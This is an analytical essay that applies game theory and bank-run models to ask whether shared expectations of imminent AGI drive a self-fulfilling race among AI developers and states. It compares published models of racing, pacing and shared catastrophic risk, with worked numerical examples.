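# Can Shared Expectations of Imminent AGI Start a Self-Fulfilling Race?

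## What would make a race to AGI self-fulfilling?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. Technology companies in the United States and abroad are trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a question of national security. In a race to AGI, these companies and governments develop AI faster than they would without rivals, and give up some safety to do so. One explanation for such a race is that each races because it expects the others to. The expectation then makes itself true, just as a rumour that a sound bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Economists have had formal models of bank runs since the early 1980s, and we can use them to work out when this explanation fits a race to AGI and when a different one fits better.

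Definitions of AGI vary. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, defines it as a technology that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, requiring systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Under either definition, "short timelines" is the belief that AGI will arrive within a few years. Several heads of leading companies have publicly expressed this belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought that AI agents smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who considered human-level AI "probably three to five years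 away". By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that begins from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research.

The alternative to racing is restraint, which means developing AI at a pace that leaves time for safety work, without necessarily stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and expected progress to still seem fast. Other heads of American AI companies soon supported the idea, but the Trump administration resisted it. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The official's reason for racing is a forecast of what a rival will do, as it would be in a self-fulfilling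 race. Whether this race is self-fulfilling depends on what Washington would do if China did pause, which the remark doesn't settle.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

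In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game, each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to show how advocates of racing see the contest between two countries. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
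| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by holding back. A promise of restraint would not help, because each side would want to break it even if it fully trusted the other to keep it.

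Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers flatter racing. They lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks of hurried development, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring lasting dominance. A player whose rival holds back is then indifferent between racing and restraint. They add that only the order of the numbers deserves any weight. If one lowers the lone racer's payoff a step further, to 2, the result is a coordination game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt:

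| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, though both players prefer mutual restraint. Which one they reach depends on their expectations, because each player does what it expects the other to do, and either expectation turns out correct if both share it.

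A prisoner's dilemma can turn into a coordination game even if the rivals and the technology stay the same. A philosophy teacher's blog post of August 2026, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. If building them costs 1 and a country that alone has them can take 2 from its rival, then building yields a gain of 1 against an unarmed rival and cuts the loss from 2 to 1 against an armed one. Each country is better off building whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both have arsenals that can survive an attack, they face a different decision, whether to launch. Striking a peaceful rival loses 2 to retaliation, while peace loses nothing. But if the rival is about to strike anyway, striking as well means losing 4 instead of 5, because it destroys some of the rival's missiles. This is a coordination game, in which each country refrains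 as long as it trusts the other to refrain.

One further term is necessary, because people often take it for proof of a self-fulfilling race. Actions are strategic complements if they become more attractive to one player the more others take them. Abraham and colleagues describe such a feedback loop in AI, in which each actor's decision to accelerate presses the others to do the same. In the two AI tables above, the gain to A from racing instead of holding back is:

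| | If B holds back | If B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 4 − 3 = +1 | 2 − 0 = +2 |
| **Coordination game** | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |

The gain rises from left to right in both rows, so racing is a strategic complement in both games, but the gain changes sign only in the coordination game. If players in a prisoner's dilemma could choose among many speeds, they might well speed up in response to one another too, although they would have raced anyway. A history of companies reacting to each other's releases therefore does not show which game they are in. Racing is also not always a strategic complement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews older models of research races that include laggards who become discouraged as the leader pulls ahead.

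### How a sound bank fails

The standard account of a self-fulfilling panic comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). It describes a sound bank, whose investments carry no risk but take time to pay off. The numbers below are from a later exposition, *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007).

A hundred people have $1 each. They can invest it in a project that pays $2 for every dollar after two periods, but returns only the original dollar if stopped after one. Such an asset is illiquid, meaning that it is worth much less if its owner has to cash it in early. Twenty-five of the hundred will need their money after one period. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and nobody else can verify the need when it comes, so they cannot buy ordinary insurance against it. A bank can offer them similar protection. It collects the $100, invests all of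 it, and promises each depositor a choice of $1.28 after one period or $1.813 after two. Cautious savers prefer this to holding the project themselves because they get $1.28 instead of $1 if they need the money early.

If only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw early, the bank pays them 25 × $1.28 = $32 by stopping $32 worth of investment. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives each of the 75 patient depositors $1.813. The bank has then kept its promise to everybody, and waiting is an equilibrium because each patient depositor gets more than the $1.28 from withdrawing early.

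Now let a patient depositor wonder how many others will withdraw. Everyone has to decide without knowing. The bank serves people in the order in which they stand in the queue and pays each the full $1.28 until it runs out, so each early withdrawal eats into what remains for those who wait. Diamond's formula gives these amounts:

| Depositors who withdraw early | Investment the bank must stop | Left for each depositor who waits | Better choice for a patient depositor |
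|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 | Wait |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 | Wait |
| 60 | $76.80 | $1.16 | Withdraw |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 | Withdraw |
| 79 or more | All $100 | Nothing | Withdraw |

A depositor who expects fewer than 56.25 per cent of depositors to withdraw is better off waiting, and one who expects more is better off joining the queue. If all hundred expect a run, all hundred queue, the first 78 collect $1.28 each, and the bank has almost nothing left for the rest. So a run is also an equilibrium. Those who ran were right to do so, given what the others did, and their forecast of a run was accurate, even though the bank's investments were just as good as when everyone waited.

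Depositors can move from one equilibrium to the other for reasons that have nothing to do with the bank. Diamond and Dybvig attribute the run to "a shift in expectations, which could depend on almost anything", and mention a bad earnings report, a run on another bank and even sunspots. Diamond adds that a newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is false, because they may believe that other readers will act on it.

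Diamond and Dybvig contrast their account with an older one they find in the economist Irving Fisher's 1911 work. In Fisher's account, the bank's assets have lost value and no longer cover its deposits, so people hurry to withdraw to cut their losses. The two kinds of run look identical from outside, but in Fisher's case calm depositors would not have saved the bank. Any observed rush to build AGI is similarly ambiguous.

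### From depositors to developers

The comparison with AGI goes as follows.

| Bank run | Race to AGI |
|---|---|
| Depositors | Companies and states that develop AI |
| Leaving the money in | Restraint |
| Withdrawing early | Accelerating |
| Place in the queue | Lead over rivals |
| The larger payment for those who wait | The benefits of AGI that developers took the time to make safe |
| Reaching an empty counter | Holding back while a rival gets to AGI first |
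| The 25 who need cash regardless | Developers who would race whatever others did |

The queue seems the weakest part of the comparison, since a developer who comes second may still gain something. In the RAND model, the second country still receives a positive payoff from adopting the technology. However, a strict queue may not be essential. In *Bank panics in scale economies*, Andolfatto and Nosal (2017) replaced the queue in a model of this kind with a fixed cost of investment and found that panics remained possible under a wide range of conditions. The fixed cost was not enough by itself, as the panics also depended on other features, including private information about who needs cash. For AGI, this means that a race can be self-fulfilling without a winner who takes everything, but only if holding back becomes a worse choice, relative to racing, when others race.

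The number of actors needed to start a run or a race also matters. In Diamond's example, the bank can survive 31 withdrawals beyond the 25 that were going to happen anyway. Only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI, so if one speeds up, that may be enough to change the best choice for all the others.

The comparison fails in other respects, because a bank run destroys value, while a race to AGI might make something valuable arrive sooner. Depositors at Diamond's bank receive $168 between them when they wait and $100 when they run, so nobody could prefer the run as a whole. Amodei, who wants a slower pace in AI, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a delay would harm people who have those diseases now. If the chance of disaster is small enough and the prize large enough, both players may prefer racing together to holding back together.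 *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calls this case "deadlock". By their own judgment, the players have then not missed a better outcome.

The value of a race can also be negative for everyone in it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race for AGI because leading is still better than following, even though each expects to lose overall after accounting for misaligned AI and global ruin. A bank run is different because depositors who withdraw in time make a profit.

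In a bank run, the only threat to depositors is each other's withdrawals, and a depositor who has the cash in hand is safe. AGI developers create a danger that threatens all of them, including the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. That risk never falls as the gap between capability and safety research grows. A firm therefore can't avoid the danger by taking the lead, which gives it a selfish reason to slow down that a depositor doesn't have.

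That reason is strongest when a country's own restraint would prevent the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country exposes both to the full shared risk. A country whose rival is already racing then loses no safety by joining in, and gains a better chance of coming first. Their model allows two equilibria because the danger deters a country from starting a race but not from joining one. This result depends on their assumption, and they acknowledge that the strategies could change if two racers brought more risk than one.

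Another difference is that Diamond's depositors choose once and simultaneously, while AI developers choose continually over years and can speed up, slow down and resume in response to what they see each other do. This ought to help restraint, because a developer that breaks away can expect the others to respond if they notice.

Finally, a bank usually has a guarantor, but AGI developers do not. A bank can announce in advance that it will stop paying out after a certain number of withdrawals, or a government can insure the deposits. In the simplest version of the model, either promise is enough to prevent a run, so it never has to be honoured. A national government could conceivably act as guarantor for the AGI companies in its own territory, but no authority stands above the United States and China. The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* goes further, saying that the world lacks the technical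 and governance tools to slow the frontier deliberately, so it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

### Four claims and a test

People who say that the race to AGI is self-fulfilling, or that nobody can risk stopping, may be making any of four claims. The claims differ in the role they give the players' beliefs, and therefore in what would end the race.

| Claim | Part played by beliefs about rivals | What would end the race |
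|---|---|---|
| Racing pays whatever others do | None | Different payoffs, for instance through penalties |
| Racing pays only if others race | They decide the outcome, and they are correct | Confidence that the others will hold back |
| Players race because they misjudge a rival | They decide the outcome, and they are wrong | Accurate information about the rival |
| A forecast of early AGI comes true because it draws in effort | None needed: the belief concerns a date | Disbelief in the forecast |

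A race to AGI is self-fulfilling in the strict sense if racing is the better choice only when others race. This is a coordination game, like a bank run. If racing is better whatever others do, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and an American president with perfect proof of Chinese restraint would still keep racing.

Misjudgement is easy to confuse with self-fulfilment because both involve a belief about a rival. A bank run involves no mistake, because everybody expects a run and that expectation brings it about. A government that races against a country which is holding back, and would go on holding back, is mistaken, and better intelligence would correct it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum feared in 2025 that something like this mistake was under way. They did not think that a race to AGI had begun, and they cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither public rhetoric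 nor the available evidence on investment showed China to be pursuing one. They worried that an American race could provoke a Chinese one, and so make the case for racing "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

If the United States races on a false belief about China and China responds, the belief becomes accurate. Better intelligence would have prevented this race at the start, but it would not stop the race once China had responded. Whether the race is then self-fulfilling in the strict sense depends on the payoffs. It is if both countries would return to restraint once each could count on the other to do the same. If one of them has since found that it wants to race regardless, the original mistake only triggered a race that had other causes.

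A forecast of when AGI will arrive can fulfill itself without a race. If a prediction that AGI is five years away brings in enough money and talent, AGI may arrive in five years instead of fifteen, even with only one developer in the world. Expectations can also drive a race without being about what a rival will do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race "driven by expectations" that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Those expectations are about the prize, and if the prize is large enough, racing is the better choice whatever a state expects its rival to do.

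A race is self-fulfilling if a different shared expectation, with the same payoffs, would have sustained restraint. Diamond's bank run meets this test because, with the same investments and the same promises to depositors, if everyone expects 25 people to withdraw, the other 75 leave their money in the bank. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet it, since both players will defect even if they expect each other to show restraint.

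The question requires the payoffs to stay the same because a treaty with heavy fines could produce restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, so its success would not be evidence about the role expectations played before it. The expectation must be shared because a player who expects restraint and slows down while the others keep racing gets the worst payoff in the table. It must also sustain restraint, meaning that once everybody has slowed down, nobody wants to start racing again.

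What people said in 2026 mostly leaves out the information this test needs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names one game in its headline, while the people in the story talk about slowing down together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and his colleague Leo Gao wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down". People in a prisoner's dilemma might also talk this way, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and so have reason to call for it. By early December, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the debate in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI were both on record as wanting to pace AI development, which is compatible with either game.

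The difference between a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma would appear only after such an agreement. Players in a coordination game will keep to it as long as they can see that the others do, so *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* identifies the hard part as "verification and assurance". In a prisoner's dilemma, players will look for ways around the agreement, so it needs a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma and argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

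Some writers attribute racing both to the incentive to get ahead and to the fear that rivals will race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on AGI argued that the United States had to win. He doubted that any treaty could hold against each side's incentive to break away "(and the fear that others will act on this incentive)". If the incentive is strong enough by itself, each side would break away even without the fear. If it is not, a credible reason to stop being afraid would be enough for the treaty to hold. To find out which is true, one would have to know what a company or government would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back. Its behaviour while they race cannot reveal this, because in either case it would race too.

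## Does the AGI race have a safe equilibrium as well as a racing one?

A race can be self-fulfilling only if restraint is an equilibrium too. Which outcomes are equilibria depends on two incentives. A player's predatory incentive is how much better off it is racing than holding back when its rival holds back. Its preemptive incentive is the same difference when its rival races. Restraint and racing are both equilibria if the predatory incentive is negative and the preemptive incentive is positive. If both incentives are positive, only racing is an equilibrium, and if both are negative, only restraint is.

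Since 2025, economists and philosophers have published several models of the AGI race. They mostly agree that racing is the better choice against a rival who is already racing, but disagree about whether it is still better when the rival holds back. Much of that disagreement is about how much danger a player's own racing adds.

### Weighing the prize against the danger

In the RAND model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline speed and an accelerated one. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B for adopting the technology later. At equal speeds each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the restrained country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, even when the slower country wins. This cost stands for dangers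 such as losing control of AGI, its misuse to make weapons, or a war between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Race** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting the upper row from the lower one gives a country's incentive to race. This is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c if its rival holds back and (0.5 − x)(A − B) if its rival races, because the country then incurs c whatever it does. The product (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the improvement in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this product exceeds c and a coordination game if it is less than c.

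RAND puts no numbers on these letters, so the values here are only an illustration, and the thresholds that follow from them are our own calculations. Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. First place is worth 80 more than second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 16, and the dividing line is c = 16.

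| Shared cost c | Gain from racing if the rival holds back | Gain from racing if the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +6 | +16 | Racing only |
| 16 | 0 | +16 | Dividing line |
| 24 | −8 | +16 | Restraint and racing |
| 200 | −184 | +16 | Restraint and racing |

If c is an expected cost, a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,600 is enough to reach the threshold. A country that values AGI at 100 might well think it would lose more than 1,600 in a catastrophe, so in this example even a small risk makes restraint an equilibrium.

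The line depends on the other assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the upside of racing may be overestimated. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, the line would fall to 8. If a lone sprinter were certain to win, so that x = 0, it would rise to 40. If copying the leader were worth more than leading, B would exceed A, and a country would do worse by racing whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues list such a second-mover advantage among the possibilities that would change their game.

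The third column of the table never changes because, in this model, the first racer creates all the danger. Suppose instead that a second racer adds further danger d. The gain from joining the race is then 16 − d, so a country stays out if d is more than 16. With c = 24 and d = 20, restraint is the only equilibrium. With c = 10 and d = 20, each country wants to do the opposite of the other, as in a game of chicken. So with these payoffs, a race is self-fulfilling only if the first racer creates more than 16 of danger and the second adds less than 16. Those conditions might hold if the danger is a single new system escaping control, but they fit less well if the danger comes from accidents, since two hurried programmes can have more accidents than one.

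### What changes when rivals can watch each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms see each other's progress and can react to it, which countries in the RAND model cannot do. Each firm can change its development speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past development. The safety threshold, meaning the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Both firms risk disaster only while the more capable one is above this threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

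Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms race all the time. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader slows down for it if that is worth the leader's while. Their first theorem gives the conditions under which each pattern is an equilibrium. It depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, rising risk. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the results are:

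| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to (1 − g)α = 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

If both firms race instead of pacing, each goes faster by 1 − g. A firm's own extra speed raises its profit growth by (1 − g)α, and its rival's extra speed lowers it by (1 − g)β, so pacing together is better for both once the rate of disaster exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm on the frontier expects its rival to race anyway, slowing down means giving up the full (1 − g)α while the rival's progress hurts it just as much. It will therefore slow down alone only if the rate of disaster exceeds (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so a race can be self-fulfilling in this model only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

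Below the lower cutoff, both firms would rather race together than pace together. This is the deadlock described in the previous section, not a prisoner's dilemma. When firms see each other's moves immediately in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two level firms at the threshold can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms punish any departure from pacing by racing forever. If the hazard's ceiling is low enough, this threat likewise sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. In RAND's one-shot game, both countries can prefer restraint yet be unable to sustain it, because a country that breaks away faces no response. The same problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's model if firms take long enough to see a rival's acceleration.

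In the paper's example of the middle region, the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research and the rival does the same after catching up, neither ever faces a disaster. If the rival is committed to racing, slowing gives the leader only a short safe period and loses it the lead. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's initial profits, while slowing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396, so the leader races immediately.

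That is a loss of only 1.5 per cent. By the paper's formulas, if the firms start level, the payoff on the same scale is 0.4 if both pace permanently and 0.3448 if both race, so they would gain about 16 per cent by pacing together. A firm that attempts restraint loses little in this example, but the attempt still isn't worth making if the firm is sure that its rival will race.

Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. When the leader slows down, both firms are safer until the rival catches up. In the RAND model, by contrast, a country that holds back gets no safety while the other one races.

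If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety research to catch up means giving up growth while the danger continues, so the firms race even under the pacing strategy. A safe equilibrium can therefore disappear if the firms wait too long to slow down. Faster safety research helps pacing but does not necessarily remove the racing equilibrium. When risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and not too steeply, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can increase capability. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

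### How likely does disaster have to be?

RAND's cost c combines the probability of a catastrophe with its severity, while *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* separates them. The paper is about artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Restraint in its model means not building superintelligence at all, which is stricter than the slower pace in the other models.

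If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability q that the builder loses control of it and both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder dominates, gaining W while the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to dominate, so the expected gain from domination is zero and each side's expected payoff is −qD.

Suppose first that the rival does not build. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and not building is worth 0. Restraint is better if qD is larger than (1 − q)W, which rearranges to

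q > W / (W + D).

If the rival builds, holding back is worth −(1 − q)W − qD and building is worth −qD. Building is therefore better by (1 − q)W, which is positive unless disaster is certain. As in the RAND model, the cost of disaster doesn't affect the choice once the rival is racing. Racing is an equilibrium on both sides of the threshold, but there is a safe equilibrium only above it.

The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50 per cent only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The formula leaves out the loser's payoff because it applies to a side that builds alone and so cannot lose the race. Ash's worry that coming second would be terrible is therefore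 a reason to join a race that the other side has started, but not to start one.

Nearly everything then depends on how bad doom is compared with winning, which is hard to estimate. One reader of the post objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad for somebody who values shaping the whole future, and added that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost for ever. If winning is twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. The post's author replied that government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, but that the heads of AI companies might. If so, a company and its government could be in different games even if they agreed on the probability of disaster.

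The upper end of the range also depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause doom. The author notes in a comment that if the loser's AI can cause it too, restraint may become the only equilibrium when the probability is high. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that each side's AI escapes control independently with probability q. By our calculation from the post's payoffs, two equilibria then exist only if q is between 10 and about 11 per cent. Above that, a side would do better not to build even if its rival did. If the loser's escaped AI caused doom only half the time, the upper limit would be about 22 per cent. As with RAND's second racer, a race is self-fulfilling over a wide range of risks only if joining it adds little danger.

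*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is also about superintelligence, but it allows one state to be ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its AI is safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the harm from a catastrophe.

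They find four "strategic worlds":

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what they expect |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Subversion | The state that is ahead pauses and the other races |

Their formulas show where each of these worlds begins. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest where a speed advantage helps a great deal (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in their notation, where a lower σ makes speed matter more). Racing is the only equilibrium if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, racing and pausing are both equilibria, and above that pausing is the only one. Pausing can be the best response to a racer here because the pausing state still wins 18 per cent of the time. Its chance of winning safely lowers the overall probability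 of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent.

The same formulas show that a race can be self-fulfilling only if the two states are fairly well matched. If the leading state would win more than about 79 per cent of the time at equal speeds, no value of C produces two equilibria in this example. A state that far ahead has little to gain from hurrying. Once the catastrophe is bad enough that the laggard would pause if the leader did, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does.

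Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023 onwards. But C measures the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so it may not have risen if governments now also think that winning is worth more. Roussel and colleagues also claim that doubts about whether superintelligence is possible favour a pause, but their formulas don't include a chance that there is nothing to win. One of the two states always wins, so what they call technological uncertainty only reduces the advantage of speed.

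### Why shared ruin can fail to deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, appears to contradict all of this. Tan argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader receives most of its value V while the follower receives a share S. With probability 1 − π it is not safe, and both suffer a loss D. The two payoffs are:

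| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **Leader** | (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I |
| **Follower** | SπV − (1 − π)D |

A player prefers to lead if the first line is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The player therefore deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose, for illustration, that V = 60, I = 10, π = 0.5, D = 100 and S = 0. Leading is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and following is worth −50. Both players expect to lose, but each still prefers to deploy first. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad (D = 1,000), leading is worth −480 and following −500, so leading is still better by 20. With D = 100, players deploy at any V above 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above 120. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With D = 1,000, it stretches from 20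 to 1,020.

The cost cancels because Tan compares deploying AGI with letting the other side deploy it, not with nobody deploying it. Tan notes that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues describes countries before a race has begun, while in his own model the race is under way and the opponent accelerates by default. The cost in RAND's model also cancels when the rival is racing, and so does doom in the forum post. The three models therefore agree about the preemptive incentive. Tan leaves out the predatory incentive, so his result cannot show that restraint would fail if both sides expected it.

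Suppose we add the missing outcome, in which both players wait and get 0. In the example, a player who deploys alone gets −30, so each prefers to wait as long as the other does. If the other is going to deploy, each still prefers to deploy first. The game now has two equilibria, as it does throughout the suicide region, because leading there is worse than 0 but better than following. With no deployment cost and nothing for the follower, the region's boundary is the same as the forum post's threshold, with V in place of W. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region, as Tan says, so there are more situations in which a race already under way is ruinous, but also more in which restraint could have lasted if both sides had expected it.

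Tan argues against relying on a safe equilibrium. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives as long as the threat of retaliation deters its rival, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides more cautious. He expects the first country with AGI to dominate the other completely, leaving it unable to retaliate. This makes restraint more dangerous for a country that trusts the wrong rival, but it doesn't make deploying alone attractive, because the country that deploys still faces the catastrophe it may cause. Tan also assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer safety research continues, so waiting together has some value, but he leaves the analysis of that value to later work.

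The cancellation also requires both sides to be equally careful. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels and gives the player a reason to hurry. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". In the example above, suppose the player puts its own chance of safe AGI at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40 per cent. The premium is 10 per cent of D, or 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first however little the AGI was worth. Those who most fear a catastrophe may therefore have the strongest reason to race if they also distrust their rivals' precautions.

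In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a conclusion close to Tan's using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "because other firms are racing." Doom would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

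The shared cost cancels out when a firm decides whether to take part, much as it does for Tan, but not when the firm decides how to divide its resources, since moving money from speed to safety makes doom less likely. This is why the number of firms and the resources of each affect the risk in this model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical number of firms and lowers it on the other.

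Dziuda's explanation would be just as true in a prisoner's dilemma as in a bank run, which it resembles. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute the danger to market structure and resources, which a change in expectations would not alter.

### The temptation to go slightly faster

Most of these models give a player two options, so it can break an agreement only by racing outright. In practice, developers can also go slightly faster than they promised. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. At any common pace, a company that goes slightly faster improves its chance of winning the prize. Going faster also raises the risk of catastrophe, but the company counts only its own part of the loss, so the pace that would be best for all three is not an equilibrium.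 If one company adopts that pace, the others slow down, but not all the way to it.

In Gan's main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that applied to all of them would extend this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent. Most of the difference comes from companies competing for the prize. If each company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule.

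Fudenberg and Koh's firms, like Gan's companies, can choose any speed between pausing and racing, but they still have a safe equilibrium because they respond to each other. Gan's companies each fix one research share for the whole period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that edges ahead soon has a rival racing to catch up, and a small lead is worth less if the rival responds before the lead can bring victory. Which model fits developers better depends on how quickly they can see each other's progress and respond to it.

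Polborn, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), reaches another answer in an earlier model, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025). In that model, all players choose the same level of risky activity in equilibrium, even if they value the prize differently. Whether a given level is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the group less reckless. In the 2026 model, more firms make the race more dangerous. The effect of adding competitors evidently depends on how the contest is modeled, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen if the number of AGI developers changed.

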